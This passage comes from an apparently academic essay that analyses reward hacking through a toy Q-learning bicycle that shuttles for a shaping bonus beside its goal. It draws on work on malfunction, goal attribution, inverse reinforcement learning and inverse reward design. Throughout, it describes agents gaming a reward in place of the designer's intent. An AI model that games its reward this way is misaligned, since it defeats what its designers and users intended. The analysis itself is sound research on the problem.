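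Papers also classify these failures differently. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses "reward hacking" as the general term for both reward gaming, where the reward function assigns reward to undesired behaviour, and reward tampering, where the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats reward hacking and specification gaming as the same thing. It separates flawed rewards from environments with bugs or missing constraints, but acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. Klassen's bonus is reward gaming under the older scheme and a flawed reward under the newer one. Neither scheme requires the agent to have had the designer's goal, and *AI Finds A Way* describes the agent as often optimizing the objective exactly as specified.

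*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also teaches that a policy optimizes the reward the designer implemented, not what the designer intended. One of its examples is a drone that collects a reward for network coverage by hovering near users while its battery drains dangerously. It recommends logging measures of the real task separately from the training reward. A designer who watched only the training reward of Klassen's bicycle would see it rise to 503.7 and conclude that training was going well.

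An older piece of advice for avoiding the problem is to reward a chess program only for winning, never for subgoals such as capturing pieces. A program rewarded for captures might find a way to take pieces at the cost of the game. Teachers of the subject describe this as achieving the subgoals without the real goal, where "real" reflects the designer's standard. If the reward for captures is high enough, a program that takes pieces and loses the game has correctly maximized its reward.

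### The prize is still in the sum

All three readings leave out the fact that the prize still counts in the agent's table. The bonus did not replace it, so the looping agent still has an entry of 100 for moving right from position 4. The agent turns back because the entry for turning back is higher, at 499.25. The phrase "in place of" makes it sound as if the goal had dropped out of the calculation, when it was outweighed by the loop.

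An observer couldn't tell from the shuttling whether the bicycle's reward includes the goal. If the designer had set the prize at zero, the optimal bicycle would ride to position 4 and shuttle in exactly the same way. With a prize of 400 points, the bicycle still shuttles even though its reward includes the goal, but at 500 it rides straight in. Raising the prize would not affect an agent whose reward left out the goal.

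A deadline has a similar effect. Suppose there is no discounting, each ride ends after 20 moves, and the table has a separate entry for each number of moves remaining. Starting from position 1, the best policy makes eight laps before entering the goal on the twentieth move, for a total of 114 points. An agent that had abandoned the goal would have no reason to finish there.

Early in training, the prize even helps to start the loop. When the agent first records 100.80 for turning back, nearly all of that is the 100 points it expects to collect after returning to position 4. The bonus adds the small surplus that makes the detour worthwhile. With more laps, the estimate climbs towards 499.25, and the prize makes up less and less of it.

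This doesn't describe looping agents that have never reached the goal. The half-trained learner that gets stuck between positions 1 and 2 has never entered the goal, so its entry for doing so is zero and the loop has nothing to outweigh. The same may have been true of the circling bicycles of 1998 if none had reached the target, a kilometre away, before they settled into circles. Such agents haven't "dropped" the goal either, because it has never influenced their tables.

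### A machine that fails at its job

The argument so far has treated the designer's standard as external to the agent. A serious objection is that people build artefacts for a purpose, and an artefact that doesn't serve its purpose has failed. Someone who calls a clock bad because it loses ten minutes a day isn't just reporting the clockmaker's preferences, since the clock is still bad after the clockmaker has died. Likewise, if the bicycle agent exists to reach the end of the row, then that is the agent's own purpose, and an agent that shuttles forever has failed at it.

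Much in the philosophy of technology supports this. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) holds that an artefact's purpose partly determines what kind of thing it is, and that its specification and design set the standard for its correct behaviour. Physical inspection alone can't supply that standard. An odometer that turns from 99,999 to 00,000 works properly if its maker wanted five digits, and has a fault if the maker wanted it to keep counting, though the wheels may move the same way in both cases. On this view, the normative reading isn't flawed for referring to a designer, since every judgement that a machine has broken down does the same.

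The objection is right that the agent fails at its function, but wrong to infer from this that the agent has abandoned a goal. A farmer may keep a cat to reduce the number of mice in the barn, which makes that the cat's function. The cat may only be after warmth, and if it sleeps by the stove all day, it fails at its function without giving up any goal of its own. A clock has a function but no goals at all. The phrase "pursues the bonus in place of the intended goal" treats the bonus and the intended goal as two things an agent might be after, but the agent's failure at its function shows only that someone wanted the intended goal.

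### Design errors and malfunctions

The objection can also mislead about where the fault lies. Floridi and colleagues distinguish two ways for an artefact to malfunction. It dysfunctions if it performs its function less reliably or effectively than one can justifiably expect of its type, like a car's starter motor with missing teeth. It misfunctions if it can do its job but also has an avoidable, undesirable effect, like a camera that takes good pictures but overheats.

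Something is dysfunctional when it performs worse than others of its type. If a ballpoint pen writes badly because of its design, every pen of that model writes badly, and Floridi and colleagues refuse to call any one of them dysfunctional, though they would also be reluctant to call it a properly functioning pen. The looping agent is in the same position, since every agent that finds the optimal policy for this reward at γ = 0.999 shuttles beside the goal, and none performs worse than its type.

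To locate faults, Floridi and colleagues break the production of software into levels and use a small program that computes factorials as their example. The looping bicycle fits the same scheme:

| Level | Factorial program | Looping bicycle | Does it fit the levels above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Obtain the factorial of an integer | Bring the bicycle to the goal | (top level) |
| Function | Take an integer and return an integer | Choose the moves with the highest return | No, because those moves never enter the goal |
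| Algorithm | Multiply the number by the factorial of the number below it, down to 0 | Q-learning | Yes, for the function chosen |
| Program | Commands in the language C | Code for the table and its updates | Yes |
| Hardware | Enough memory to run it | Enough memory to run it | Yes |

The mistake is in the step from the specification to the function. Floridi and colleagues give a comparable example, in which a designer decides that a screwdriver should turn screws by hitting them. Everything below that step can work perfectly. They say that software with this kind of fault may well work correctly "for the unintended design", which describes the bicycle fairly well.

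The distinction affects how the problem can be fixed. In the camera example, the maker can repair a single camera that overheats because of a faulty part, but has to recall the whole model if every copy overheats. Similarly, if an agent loops because it hasn't yet explored enough, more training on the same reward can fix it. If it loops because looping is the optimal policy, the designer has to change the reward, the discount factor or the task.

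Separating design errors from malfunctions won't refute someone who calls the machine itself faulty by comparing it with a wider class. Floridi and colleagues allow that a model of camera that never takes pictures could count as dysfunctional compared with cameras in general. By the same reasoning, the looping bicycle is dysfunctional compared with agents for reaching the end of a row. Klassen's own bicycle also complicates the comparison, because he offers it to students as a warning about careless bonuses, and only a looping agent can serve as that warning.

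Philosophers also disagree about whether a machine that correctly carries out a bad design miscomputes. Fresco and Primiero count design errors as a type of miscomputation, alongside malfunctions. Dewhurst replies in *Mechanistic miscomputation* that a programmer's mistake can't make a physically sound computing mechanism miscompute. Both positions trace a design error to the people who made it, so the mistake behind the bicycle's loop is the designer's, whether or not the loop is a miscomputation.

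De Haas and Houkes (2025) raise a more direct challenge in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, rejecting the view that every software failure is either a hardware fault or a design error. They argue that software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and that so many people and processes contribute to making and running it that its performance can vary without a fault of either kind. If they are right, we can't automatically attribute a complicated program's failure to its designer.

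The argument is weak in Klassen's row, where the table has seven entries and anyone with a calculator can derive them all from the reward, so the designer could have predicted the loop before the first ride. But the attribution to the designer depends on that derivation, which designers of larger agents can rarely carry out. They write the reward and the learning rule, and training determines the rest. When such an agent loops, someone has to compare its behaviour with the best possible behaviour under the reward before blaming the reward.

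## Whether an optimal lookup table has a goal at all

People who deny that the looping agent ever had the designer's goal often add that it pursues exactly the return it was given. That also attributes a goal to the agent, so it needs its own justification.

Some researchers would attribute a goal to the table by definition. The reward hypothesis holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as the maximization of a reward signal, which would make the given return the goal of any agent whose policy is optimal for it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts this hypothesis as one of the field's dogmas. Even someone who accepts it needs a way to tell which things have goals, since a railway timetable is also a lookup table and nobody thinks it has one.

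### Predicting the next move

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a practical test, whether talk of goals helps an observer predict what a thing will do. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes two of his strategies for predicting behaviour. In the physical stance, the observer predicts from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. In the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent and predicts from the beliefs and desires it ought to have.

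Three examples show how the test works. If we say a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws describe it better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, the part that proposes moves, plays Go well even without search. A mechanical description of it is mostly a long list of weights, while "it wants to win" is short.

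Klassen's bicycle at γ = 0.999 is close to the thermostat. Its whole policy is to move right from positions 1, 2 and 3 and left from position 4. An observer would need three reward values, the discount factor and a calculation to get the same prediction from "it wants as much return as possible", so attributing a goal to it saves no effort. Doing so would save a lot of effort with the 1998 balancing agent, whose table had 31,104 entries. "It is trying not to fall" is much shorter than the table, though an observer can't predict from it which of the nine possible actions comes next.

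Attributing a goal to the table is more useful for predicting the effect of training. If the designer raises the prize from 100 to 600 points and resumes training, "it wants return" correctly predicts that the bicycle will end up riding into the goal, which can't be predicted from the list of four moves. But this is a prediction about the table together with its update rule, because once training has stopped, the bicycle keeps turning back whatever the prize is.

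The designer's goal does badly on Dennett's test because "It wants to reach the end of the row" correctly predicts the moves from the first three positions but gets every move from position 4 wrong.

### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a calculation. An observer can describe a system as a device that maps inputs to outputs by a rule, or as an agent that is assumed to pick the best action for some goal, apart from random errors. Each description assigns a probability to the observed moves. The method averages these probabilities separately over all the devices and all the goals under consideration, and gives the two averages equal weight. By Bayes' rule, the type of description with the higher average is then more probable.

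They tested it on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. A device could react only to its last move and to whatever was in the cell ahead. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was more than 900 times as probable as the device description. The agent description was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though it needed only 36. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was more than 200 million times as probable as the agent description.

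That result may not settle the matter for circling bicycles, because none of the four goals rewards circling, so the agent description could not explain the path. The same formulas give different results for Klassen's bicycle depending on which goals the observer allows. Suppose the observer sees 25 choices, one at position 2 and then 12 each at positions 3 and 4, and lets the device react to the bicycle's position.

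| Description | Probability of the 25 moves |
|---|---|
| Agent that maximizes the given return | 1 in 26 |
| Device that reacts to its position | 1 in 338 |
| Agent that tries to reach the end of the row | 1 in about 135 million |

If the goal is the given return, the right move at every position is known in advance, and the observer only has to learn how often the bicycle errs. When all error rates are equally likely beforehand, the probability of 25 correct moves out of 25 is 1/26. Under the device description, the observer has to learn a separate habit for each position, so the same moves have a probability of 1/2 × 1/13 × 1/13, or 1/338. If the goal is the end of the row, 12 of the 25 moves are errors.

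The given return is therefore favored over the device description by 13 to 1, and the device description is favored over the designer's goal by about 400,000 to 1. The first result is easily reversed. If the observer starts with 14 equally likely goals and only one of them fits, the device description is favored instead.

Widening the range of devices to include every rule that a computer can follow causes a different problem. One of the devices is then a program that takes a goal and plans for it, so almost any agent can pass as a device if that program is added to its description. Orseau and colleagues suggest a penalty for devices that take a long time to compute. They note that everything may then look like an agent, since the agent description isn't penalized for the time spent planning, and propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate. They present the result as a subjective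 probability, which depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge.

The method can also detect changes of goal. In one test, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another before reaching the first. The method favoured the agent description only if that description allowed for occasional switches. Given a log of a bicycle that reached the goal on its early rides and shuttled later, the method could well report that the bicycle had switched goals, because it works from moves alone and can't detect that only an estimate changed.

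### What the shuttling rules out

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how an agent's choices depend on its reward. One possible model is that the agent always chooses optimally.

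An observer who assumes this about the bicycle must reject the base reward. Without the bonus, a bicycle at position 4 that makes a lap before going in gets −1 − γ + 100γ², which is less than 100 for any discount factor γ up to 1. A bicycle that never goes in only loses points. The observer must also reject every potential-shaped version of the base reward, since these have the same optimal policies.

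Many other rewards also fit the policy. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) identify exactly which ones fit when the observed policy takes every optimal action at least some of the time. A reward fits if we can assign each state a value such that the expected sum of the reward and the discounted value of the next state equals the current state's value for every action the policy takes, and is less than it for every other action.

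This class contains every potential-shaped version of the given reward, some of which look nothing like it. The table shows the result of setting each position's potential to its optimal value, with zero at the goal.

| Move | Given reward | With this shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Right from position 1, 2 or 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Left from position 2 | −1 | −0.006 |
| Left from position 3 | −1 | −0.003 |
| Left from position 4 | −1 | 0 |
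| Into the goal | 100 | −399.25 |

Both rewards make the same policy optimal, so nobody can tell from the shuttling alone whether the bicycle is passing up a prize or avoiding a penalty. A reward of 1 point for each move from position 4 to position 3, and nothing for any other move, also fits this behavior.

An observer who watches a single ride learns even less. A bicycle that starts at position 3 never visits positions 1 and 2, so the observer can assign almost any rewards there, as long as they don't make leaving the loop worthwhile.

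The inference can also go wrong if the behavioural model is slightly off. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99 when the true one is 0.999. At 0.99, the optimal policy for the given reward is to ride into the goal, so the observer has to reject the reward that produced the behaviour. Skalse and Abate argue that nobody will ever eliminate all errors in behavioural models, except perhaps in very narrow domains, and they study how large an error the inference can tolerate. A four-position row with a known learning rule is a very narrow domain, so it may be an exception.

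Observing behaviour in more than one environment can reduce the ambiguity. Suppose a one-way gate stops the bicycle from going back from position 4 to position 3. An agent retrained on the given reward would shuttle between positions 2 and 3. An agent retrained on the reward for moving from 4 to 3 could never earn it, so it would have no reason to prefer any move.

With a table, though, this experiment works only if the agent trains again. The old table would make the bicycle ride to position 4 and push against the gate forever, which earns nothing under either reward. The experiment shows something about the reward and the learning rule, but little about what goal, if any, the old table had.

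### An agent that wants the goal and keeps failing

The case against the designer's goal assumes that the bicycle agent chooses well. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It explains a policy by a reward together with a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. Its first theorem states that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof is trivial, since a planner may ignore the reward and produce the same policy every time.

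For the bicycle's four moves, the possible explanations include the following:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| The given reward | Maximizes return |
| The base reward | Chooses well at positions 1 to 3 and always errs at position 4 |
| The given reward with all signs reversed | Minimizes return |
| 1 point for each of the four moves it makes, 0 for others | Takes the largest immediate reward |
| Zero for every move | Makes these four moves whatever the reward |

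Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. If simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation, entries like the last two are among the simplest, because a short program can build them from the policy itself. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner hardly changes the length, so choosing by simplicity doesn't even distinguish an agent's goal from its opposite. Unlike the ambiguity among rewards for an optimal agent, this problem doesn't necessarily go away when the observer sees the agent in more environments.

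People nevertheless often infer goals from failures. If a child keeps walking to the end of a diving board and back, we assume that she wants to dive and is scared, though she might just like walking on diving boards. Armstrong and Mindermann say people agree on such judgements because they share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They argue that observation alone can't supply these assumptions.

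We can read the bicycle's program, so we don't have to guess at its planner. The program picks the action with the largest entry for the current position, and in the optimal table all the entries are correct. To claim that the bicycle's goal is the end of the row, we would have to suppose that it chooses perfectly in three positions and makes a mistake in the fourth every time, but no part of the program corresponds to that mistake.

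### Three tables with the same behaviour

Reading the program raises a new question, because different kinds of table can produce the same four moves. Here is what three of them contain for position 4:

| Kind of table | Moving left | Moving right |
|---|---|---|
| Q-table | 499.25 | 100 |
| Action probabilities | 1 | 0 |
| Outcomes and rewards | Leads to position 3, −1 point | Leads to the goal, 100 points |

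Anyone who knows the row and the discount factor can recover the reward for a move from the Q-table by taking the move's entry and subtracting 0.999 times the best entry at the next position. For turning back at position 4, this gives 499.25 − 0.999 × 500.75, or about −1, the actual reward for that move. Skalse and colleagues prove that this works in general, except that when an action has several possible outcomes, only the average reward over them can be recovered.

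A table of action probabilities, unlike a Q-table, contains no estimates of return. A policy-gradient method can produce such a table by making an action more probable when a high return follows it. After training, the table records only that the bicycle turns back at position 4, which an observer could learn by watching. If pursuing return requires an internal estimate of it, then only the bicycle with the Q-table pursues return, even though the bicycle with the probability table rides identically.

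It is less clear what makes a number in the Q-table an estimate of return. If someone adds 1,000 to both entries for position 4 after training ends, the bicycle still turns back, because its choice depends only on which entry is larger. If training were still running, the updates would gradually remove the extra 1,000, because the rewards that followed would fall short of the estimate. So an entry is an estimate of return because of the process that corrects it. Wiewiora's two learners support this, since they make the same choices even though one table estimates return with shaping and the other estimates return without it.

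An agent that plans uses the table of outcomes and rewards. Butlin (2022) describes a planning algorithm called R-Max in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. R-Max learns where each action leads and how much reward to expect. It then works out every possible sequence of actions for a fixed number of steps ahead and takes the first action of the best sequence.

Suppose a bicycle of this type has learned the whole row and looks three moves ahead, with γ = 0.999. At position 4 it can enter the goal for 100 points, or it can go left, come back and then enter, for −1 + 1.998 + 99.80 = 100.80 points, so it goes left. At position 3, the best plan is to move right and enter the goal, so it moves right. Back at position 4, it compares the same plans as before and goes left again. From positions 1 and 2 it moves right, so it behaves exactly like the optimal Q-table.

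Unlike the Q-table, this bicycle stores the goal as a place that a particular move leads to. At positions 3 and 4, every plan it makes ends at the goal, but it never arrives because each new plan has room for one more lap. It would be odd to say that it has abandoned the goal rather than postponed it. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* argues that systems that search forward with a model in this way are capable of a form of agency beyond the minimal kind it attributes to reinforcement learners.

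### How the table got its entries

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought only a system that learns can be an agent. In Butlin's summary, Dretske counts a system's output as an action if it meets three conditions. An internal state of the system must correlate with a feature of the environment, the system must learn to produce the output when it is in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets these conditions if its visual system responds to red pellets and the pellets taste good.

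Butlin objects that the conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, trained by labelling pictures and then receiving the correct labels. It learned to label pandas correctly because some of its internal states correlated with pictures of pandas, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything. He therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value. It must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and work to increase a certain kind of feedback over a whole episode. AlexNet fails this requirement because its labels don't affect which picture comes next.

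The bicycle's turn at position 4 clearly meets Butlin's condition. Turning back loses a point and going on to the end of the row earns 100, so a learner that considered only immediate reward would go on. The bicycle turns back because training has passed value backwards from the bonuses that follow. On Butlin's account, this makes it an agent whose goal is more reward over the episode, because reward was the feedback that determined which table entries increased. The designer wanted the bicycle to reach the end of the row, but this affected training only through the 100 points for each arrival.

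The twin with the action probabilities qualifies too, if it learned from reward in the same way. Butlin accepts learners with very little internal structure. One of his examples, Monte Carlo control, averages the total reward that followed each action in each state and doesn't record where the action led. It still qualifies, because where an action leads affects the total reward.

Two physically identical tables can also differ in whether they have a goal, depending on how they were produced. A designer could solve Bellman's equation on paper and type the seven values into a new bicycle. This bicycle would have no goal, since Butlin holds that planning from a model supplied by the programmer isn't enough for agency without learning. A bicycle that learned by copying the correct move in each position, as AlexNet learned from labels, would have no goal either. A bicycle that learned from reward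 keeps its goal even after training has ended.

This result is a problem for anyone who wants to use goals for prediction, because all these bicycles make the same moves. According to Butlin, Dennett made a related objection to Dretske's theory, asking why learning should matter when design or evolution can set up the same connections. Butlin replies that without a learning requirement, plants and thermostats would be agents, but he admits that this doesn't fully justify the requirement.

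History is more useful for explaining behavior. The trained bicycle turns back because turning back led to more reward for that bicycle, whereas the copy turns back because it imitates the examples it was given. Defining goals by history also gives a fairly thin notion of a goal, and Butlin says explicitly that he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a target

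According to one argument from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, an agent trained with reward doesn't necessarily seek reward. The argument mainly concerns policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. With these methods, the agent picks an action, the reward comes afterwards, and training strengthens the computations that led to the action. If the agent was responding to a piece of litter when it earned the reward, training strengthens its response to litter. The process doesn't require the agent to represent reward or to choose actions to get it.

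On this view, a reward function is more like a training schedule than a list of what is worth having. In reward shaping, for example, Klassen's designer gives 3 points for a move to the right to teach the bicycle the way to the goal, not because the designer believes the move is worth 3 points.

The argument has much less force for an optimal table, as its own treatment of value iteration shows. Value iteration applies Bellman's equation to all the entries repeatedly, so the value of a distant reward spreads back to every state from which the agent can reach it. After enough rounds, the policy leads the agent to the reward regardless of what the agent used to do. According to the argument, the corresponding guarantees for learners require the agent to keep trying every action, and a real-world agent that did so would soon destroy itself. In a row of four positions, however, the agent can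 try everything safely and quickly.

The argument also provides a test for whether an agent optimizes reward, which is whether it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. An agent can pass without representing reward at all. The optimal bicycle passes because, without the prize, it would still shuttle for the bonus instead of going to the goal.

A policy-gradient learner in the same row fits the argument better. Suppose it always moves right from positions 1 to 3 and turns back from position 4 with probability p. With γ = 0.999, its expected return from position 4 is as follows:

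| p | Expected return |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 100.01 |
| 0.5 | 100.80 |
| 0.9 | 107.06 |
| 0.99 | 165.96 |
| 1 | 499.25 |

Most of the gain from turning back comes only when the learner does it almost every time. A learner that enters the goal 99 times out of 100 earns almost nothing extra by turning back a little more often, and it has little experience of turning back to learn from. If training stops there, the bicycle will finish nearly all its rides but collect only about a fifth of the return it could, so it would be false to say that it pursues exactly the return it was given.

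Some critics of the argument reply that "the agent's target" is ambiguous. The learning algorithm has a target, since it changes the policy in whatever direction increases return, but the policy it produces may have a different target or none. Similarly, biologists can say that natural selection favours genes that leave more copies without claiming that animals care about their genes. The two targets differ in the half-trained policy-gradient bicycle, but they coincide in the optimal Q-table as far as behaviour goes, because the policy takes the action with the highest return in every state.

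Others object that the argument leaves out agents that plan, and some consider the learners it covers a narrow and largely obsolete class. An agent like R-Max adds up predicted rewards before each move, so it plainly compares rewards. Under the argument, this is true of AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans over all computable environments, but doubtful for systems that combine search with a trained network, where much of the computation may happen outside the search. The type of algorithm doesn't settle whether the resulting policy optimizes reward, since a learner without a model may produce one that does, such as the optimal Q-table, and a learner with a model may produce one that doesn't.

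## Agents given a different goal on purpose, and agents built to infer the designer's

In Klassen's row, the agent's reward differs from the designer's goal by mistake. A designer may also make the two differ on purpose, because some agents do a job better when rewarded for something else. Or the designer may build an agent that treats its reward as information about what the designer wants. Researchers have formalized both designs and defined the designer's goal separately from the agent's, so we can check whether "in place of the intended goal" is true of each agent itself.

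### Choosing a reward by its results

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguish the reward an agent learns from and the function that scores its whole life. They call the score fitness because they also have evolution in mind. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, call the two roles guidance and evaluation, and point out that reinforcement learning normally uses one reward for both. The optimal reward problem is to find the best reward for guidance:

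R* = the reward R, among the candidates, that maximizes E[U(h)] when agent A learns from R in environment M.

Here h is the history of everything the agent observes and does, and U(h) is the designer's score for that history. The designer lets the agent learn from each candidate reward and keeps the one that produces the highest average U(h). The chosen reward depends on the agent and the environment as well as on the designer's goal. If the designer's own reward is among the candidates, the chosen reward does at least as well as the designer's own.

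Singh, Lewis and Barto tried this with a Q-learner that ran for 75,000 steps on a 6 × 6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. It scored a point for every step on which it wasn't hungry. Drinking scored nothing, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Of the 3,240 rewards they tested, the best gave −0.05 per step when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, so it penalized thirst by 0.04 even though the score didn't count thirst. Every reward that beat the best one that ignored thirst also penalized thirst. But some rewards made relief from thirst so valuable that the agent didn't eat often enough, a problem much like the bicycle's with the bonus.

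### Why a limited agent may need another goal

With unlimited time, a Q-learner rewarded only for eating would have learned to drink as well. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a different reward helps because it compensates for an agent's limits, such as limited learning time. In several of their experiments, a simulated bird looks for worms on a 3 × 3 grid, and the designer wants it to eat as many as possible. The bird learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan, but the model treats each observation as if it were the complete state of the world.

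In one experiment, the bird can't see the worm until reaching it and can't remember where it has looked. In another, two cells form a dark room where the bird's position sensor can't distinguish between them. The table shows the average number of worms eaten per step.

| Bird | Hidden worm | Dark room |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 0.0044 |
| Gets the designer's own reward | 0.0000086 | 0.0138 |
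| Gets the best reward found | 0.0745 | 0.0895 |
| Benchmark without the limitation | 0.1153 | 0.0903 |

(The benchmark for the hidden worm remembers where it has searched. The one for the dark room is the best agent that stays out of the room.)

In the dark room, a bird given the designer's own reward keeps entering the room and leaving on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side. The best reward found also includes a reward for eating worms, but it penalizes the bird for being where its model predicts badly and adds a small bonus for actions it has rarely tried. A bird given this reward takes the long way round and eats a worm about every 11 steps, compared with every 72 steps for the bird that loops.

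With the hidden worm, the best reward gives 0.147 for eating and up to 0.989 for an action that the bird hasn't taken recently in the same situation. The bird still eats thousands of times as many worms as one rewarded only for eating them, because the reward for variety makes up for the bird's lack of memory.

Klassen's 3-point bonus can help a limited agent too. Suppose a bicycle adds up the rewards for only the next two moves, with γ = 0.999, and breaks ties at random. With the base reward, all its plans from position 2 have the same total, so it needs six moves on average to get from position 1 to the goal instead of four. In a row of a hundred positions, it would need about 9,600 moves. With the bonus, it moves right every time. From the last position it enters the goal, because the 100 points there are more than the 0.998 it would get for moving back and forth once.

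The bonus solves the optimal reward problem for this bicycle, because no other reward could get it to the goal sooner. But a bicycle that looks three moves ahead turns back under the same bonus, as the planning bicycle did in the earlier example.

A difference between the designer's goal and the agent's is not in itself a failure. Both bicycles get a reward that differs from the designer's goal in the same way, but only one fails by the designer's standard. Bratman and colleagues say that a designer who builds in a different reward is in effect "misleading" the agent about the true objective to help it overcome its limitations.

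This defence of a different reward doesn't apply to the optimal table. Bratman and colleagues state that an agent with no limitations in its environment gains nothing from a different reward, so the bonus can only do harm once training is complete.

A reward that suits one agent's limits may also fail when the agent improves, as it does when the bicycle agent starts to look one move further ahead. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* warns against tuning a reward by trial and error to improve an agent's performance, unless the designer tunes only a shaping reward that is defined separately from the true one. It classifies 13 of the 19 self-driving papers it reviews as using shaping. One of the 13 penalized lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably.

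Potential-based shaping is safer when it is sufficient. Klassen's potentials would also get the bicycle that looks two moves ahead to the goal, and would keep working if it looked further ahead. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (2011), show that potentials can do as well as any other reward if the planner's only limitation is not looking far enough ahead. Planners that estimate outcomes from random samples also make errors in the middle of their plans. A potential changes a plan's value only through the plan's first and last states, so an unrestricted reward can correct errors that a potential can't.

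### Treating the reward as a clue

The optimal reward problem assumes that the designer knows how to score behaviour and that the agent is limited. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, study the opposite case, where the designer is the one who makes mistakes. Their agent treats the given reward as an observation about the intended one. They assume that a designer is likely to choose a reward if it leads to good behaviour, by the designer's own standard, in the environment the designer had in mind. As a formula:

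P(given reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(βV).

V is the return, measured by the intended reward, that the designer could expect in that environment from an agent pursuing the given reward. The number β expresses how good the designer is at choosing rewards. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the designer becomes more likely to choose the best reward available. The agent then applies Bayes' rule:

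P(intended reward | given reward) ∝ P(intended reward) × exp(βV) / Z.

Z is the sum of exp(βV) over all the rewards the designer could have given. The agent has to compute it separately for each possible intended reward, which is hard in large problems because every term requires working out how an agent would behave.

Suppose the agent in Klassen's row starts out thinking the designer is equally likely to want the bicycle to reach the end or to shuttle forever. Each intention has a value of 1 if it is fulfilled and 0 if it isn't. The designer could have offered 3 points for moving right, 3 points for moving left, or no bonus, and expected the bicycle to look only two moves ahead. With β = 3, exp(βV) is 20.1 for a reward that leads to the intended result and 1 for a reward that doesn't.

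| Possible reward | What the two-move bicycle does | Weight if the end is intended | Weight if shuttling is intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for moving right | Reaches the end | 20.1 | 1 |
| Bonus for moving left | Shuttles | 1 | 20.1 |
| No bonus | Reaches the end eventually | 20.1 | 1 |

The designer would choose the bonus for moving right with probability 20.1/41.2, or 0.49, if the goal is for the bicycle to reach the end, and with probability 1/22.1, or 0.045, if the goal is for it to shuttle. Since the designer did choose that bonus, the odds are about 11 to 1 that the intended goal is the end. An agent that reasons this way would treat the bonus as a clue to the direction of the goal and ride to the end, even if it could plan far enough ahead to see that shuttling earns more points.

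The inference works only because the designer did not have the loop in mind. Suppose the agent believes that the designer expected an optimal bicycle with γ = 0.999. Either bonus would then lead to shuttling, and a designer who wanted the bicycle at the end would probably have offered no bonus. The same calculation then gives odds of 11 to 1 in favour of shuttling.

### A robot that has never seen lava

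Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot that crosses a grid to reach a target. The designer wants it to arrive quickly and stay off the grass, and chooses a reward with a map of dirt and grass in mind. The test maps are 5% lava, which the designer wants the robot to avoid but forgot to mention. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often the robot entered a lava cell.

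A robot that takes the reward literally may drive across lava. One that uses inverse reward design can work out that the reward doesn't show how the designer values lava, because any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the designer's map. In the experiments, it avoided the lava.

Another version of the test is closer to looping for points. The robot has two sensors whose readings of the terrain match on the designer's map, but on the test maps one sensor reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a racing game where points are correlated with winning when the designer chooses the reward, but not later. The robot that inferred the designer's goal went to the lava cells less often than the robot that took the reward literally, and it preferred a target that both sensors identified as the target.

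In another experiment, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell instead of its terrain type. The method did about as well as before when the designer's reward was based directly on these numbers. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could label lava as the target. The robot that used inference had to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels with a reward that was a weighted sum of the 50 numbers, but the labels don't depend on the numbers in such a simple way.

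Inference alone didn't keep the robot out of the lava, because a robot that maximizes the average return over all the possible intended rewards behaves as if the average reward were certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made it plan for the worst of the rewards it considered plausible. It then avoided lava because lava might be bad, without having learned what the designer thought of it. The researchers acknowledge that the same caution would keep it away from an unexpected pot of gold. The tests used a simulated designer, and in the simpler ones the program picked the given reward at random, so the results don't show how well the method would interpret a person's mistakes.

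### A goal the agent can really leave

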